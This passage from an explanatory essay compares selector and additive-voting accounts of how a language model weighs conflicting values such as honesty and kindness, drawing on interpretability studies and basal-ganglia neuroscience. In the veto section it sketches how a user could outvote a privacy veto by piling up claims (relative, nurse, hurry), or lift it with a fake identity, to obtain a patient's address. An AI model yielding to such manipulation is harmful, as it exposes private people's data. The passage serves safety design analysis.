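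A better test would hold honesty fixed at a level where it clearly wins, strengthen kindness in small steps, and measure the logits at one word. If the model keeps the losing value's route closed, the logits should stay flat until kindness is strong enough to win, whereas if it adds the two values' effects together, the logits should change steadily from the first step. Jaipersaud and Creager found additive margins, which are closer to the steady change, but they averaged over wordings and varied the goals and harms in the prompt instead of the model's internal values.

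### A scale for unlike values

Both arrangements need a common scale for honesty, kindness and caution. A selector can pick the strongest value from their order alone, but adding the values up requires a more exact scale that also measures how much stronger one is than another.

Squaring the strengths in the example raises honesty from 3 to 9, and kindness and caution from 2 to 4 each. Honesty is still the strongest, so a selector that picks the strongest value still chooses plain speech. Adding the strengths favoured softening by 4 to 3 before squaring, but favours plain speech by 9 to 8 afterwards. Whether weaker values together outweigh a stronger one can therefore depend on how the system measures strength.

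Logits put every component's contribution to a word's score on a common scale. That scale measures influence over words, which may not match how much a value ought to matter. A component could have a large effect on the reply just because the training data contained many examples of the behavior it promotes.

The scale may also change with context. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard questionnaire about values with their choices in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, abstract values concerned with the wider system generally ranked lower, and practical values concerned with people and relationships ranked higher. A model's answer about how much it values honesty may therefore be a poor guide to how honest it will be with a hopeful poet.

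Jaipersaud and Creager found more consistency within their own task. When they placed the same conflicts in a fictional story, the model moved towards refusal, but the order of the conflicts from most to least risky stayed largely the same. In another version, the letter the model favoured predicted almost perfectly whether it would then use a software tool to carry out the harmful action. A scale may therefore carry over between ways of presenting one conflict, even if not from general questions to particular cases.

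### Vetoes that are on by default

Some values are meant to act as vetoes. For example, an assistant might have to keep a patient's address private whatever reasons the user gives for revealing it. One way to implement this is to add a vote against disclosure with a strength of, say, 10. That vote would defeat most requests, but eleven considerations that each support disclosure with a strength of 1 would outvote it. A user could try to add such considerations one at a time by claiming to be a relative, then a nurse, then in a hurry.

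Another arrangement inhibits disclosure by default and lifts the inhibition only under certain conditions, such as a verified request from the patient's doctor. While the inhibition is complete, the patient's address stays private however strongly other signals favour disclosing it. This protection depends on the mechanism that recognises the conditions, which can make mistakes. In Claude, for example, a familiar name can wrongly switch off the default refusal, and the model then gives a false answer. A persuasive fake identity might lift the inhibition on disclosure in the same way, and one successful deception would be enough to reveal the address.

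Too many default vetoes can also make a system passive. Guyenet describes a former miner called Jim who had abulia, a loss of will usually associated with damage to the basal ganglia and connected circuits. Jim sat or stood without moving unless someone prompted him. Guyenet attributes this to the basal ganglia becoming insensitive to bids, so that even the most appropriate action stays inhibited. A fault in a selector can evidently also make it hard to end an action, since Jim sometimes went on lifting his spoon to his mouth for two minutes after his plate was empty.

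The two kinds of veto can be combined. A gate could block disclosure by default, and a strong vote against disclosure could remain after the gate opens. A mistaken identity check would then lead to disclosure only if there were also substantial support for disclosing. This is less simple than a single gate, but a wrongful disclosure would require two different failures.

### One large fault or many small shifts

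If a central selector keeps every harmful response inhibited, a fault that disables the selector could release all of them. The rats that turned compulsively towards every touch had lost inhibition in this way. The damage could be severe, but it should be easy to notice because the system would behave strangely in many unrelated situations at once. Engineers would also know which part to test and protect.

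With outvoting, behaviour can change without any single component failing. In the poem example, softening wins by 1. If further training shifted each of 20 components by 0.06 in favour of plain speech, the total shift would be 1.2, enough to change the reply, yet each component would look almost normal. Tests might also miss the change, since any conflict with a margin above 1.2 would still have the same outcome. Developers who recorded the margins as well as the final choices would be more likely to notice the shift before it changed any behaviour.

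The two arrangements can fail in similar ways. Small errors in the saliences that reach a central selector could also go unnoticed, even if the selector worked perfectly. Distributed systems can also have single points of failure. Mini and colleagues described the maze network's goals as redundant and distributed, yet they could often redirect the network by changing one activation. Ma and colleagues weakened several values at once by silencing heads that the values shared.

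### From names and facts to values

Most of the circuits researchers understand in detail handle names, repeated words and facts, and studying them may reveal little about values. In the sentence about Mary and John, one word is correct and a few heads can promote it, but no single word represents kindness, which can affect the order of points, the choice of examples and what the reply leaves out. A value may also apply to situations that look nothing alike, so the model might need a more general mechanism. That mechanism could be the central selector that studies of names have failed to find.

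A value can affect what a language model writes only through the same components as any other influence. Kindness, for example, must change attention, alter the residual stream or add to the scores of words, and its effects then pass through the same softmax. Some evidence also suggests that models represent moral concepts in a similar form to other concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different moral concerns correspond to clearly separate directions in a model's activity, and tests their effect on the model's moral judgements by changing them. The default refusal is also close to a value, because training taught the model to admit ignorance instead of guessing.

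This reply shows that findings about names and facts are relevant, but not that models combine values in the same way. Attention heads and directions in the residual stream could form a circuit that selects between values, just as they form one for names. To find out, researchers would have to trace a model's activity while honesty and kindness favor different responses, change the strength of each value separately, and check whether the losing value still contributes to the scores.
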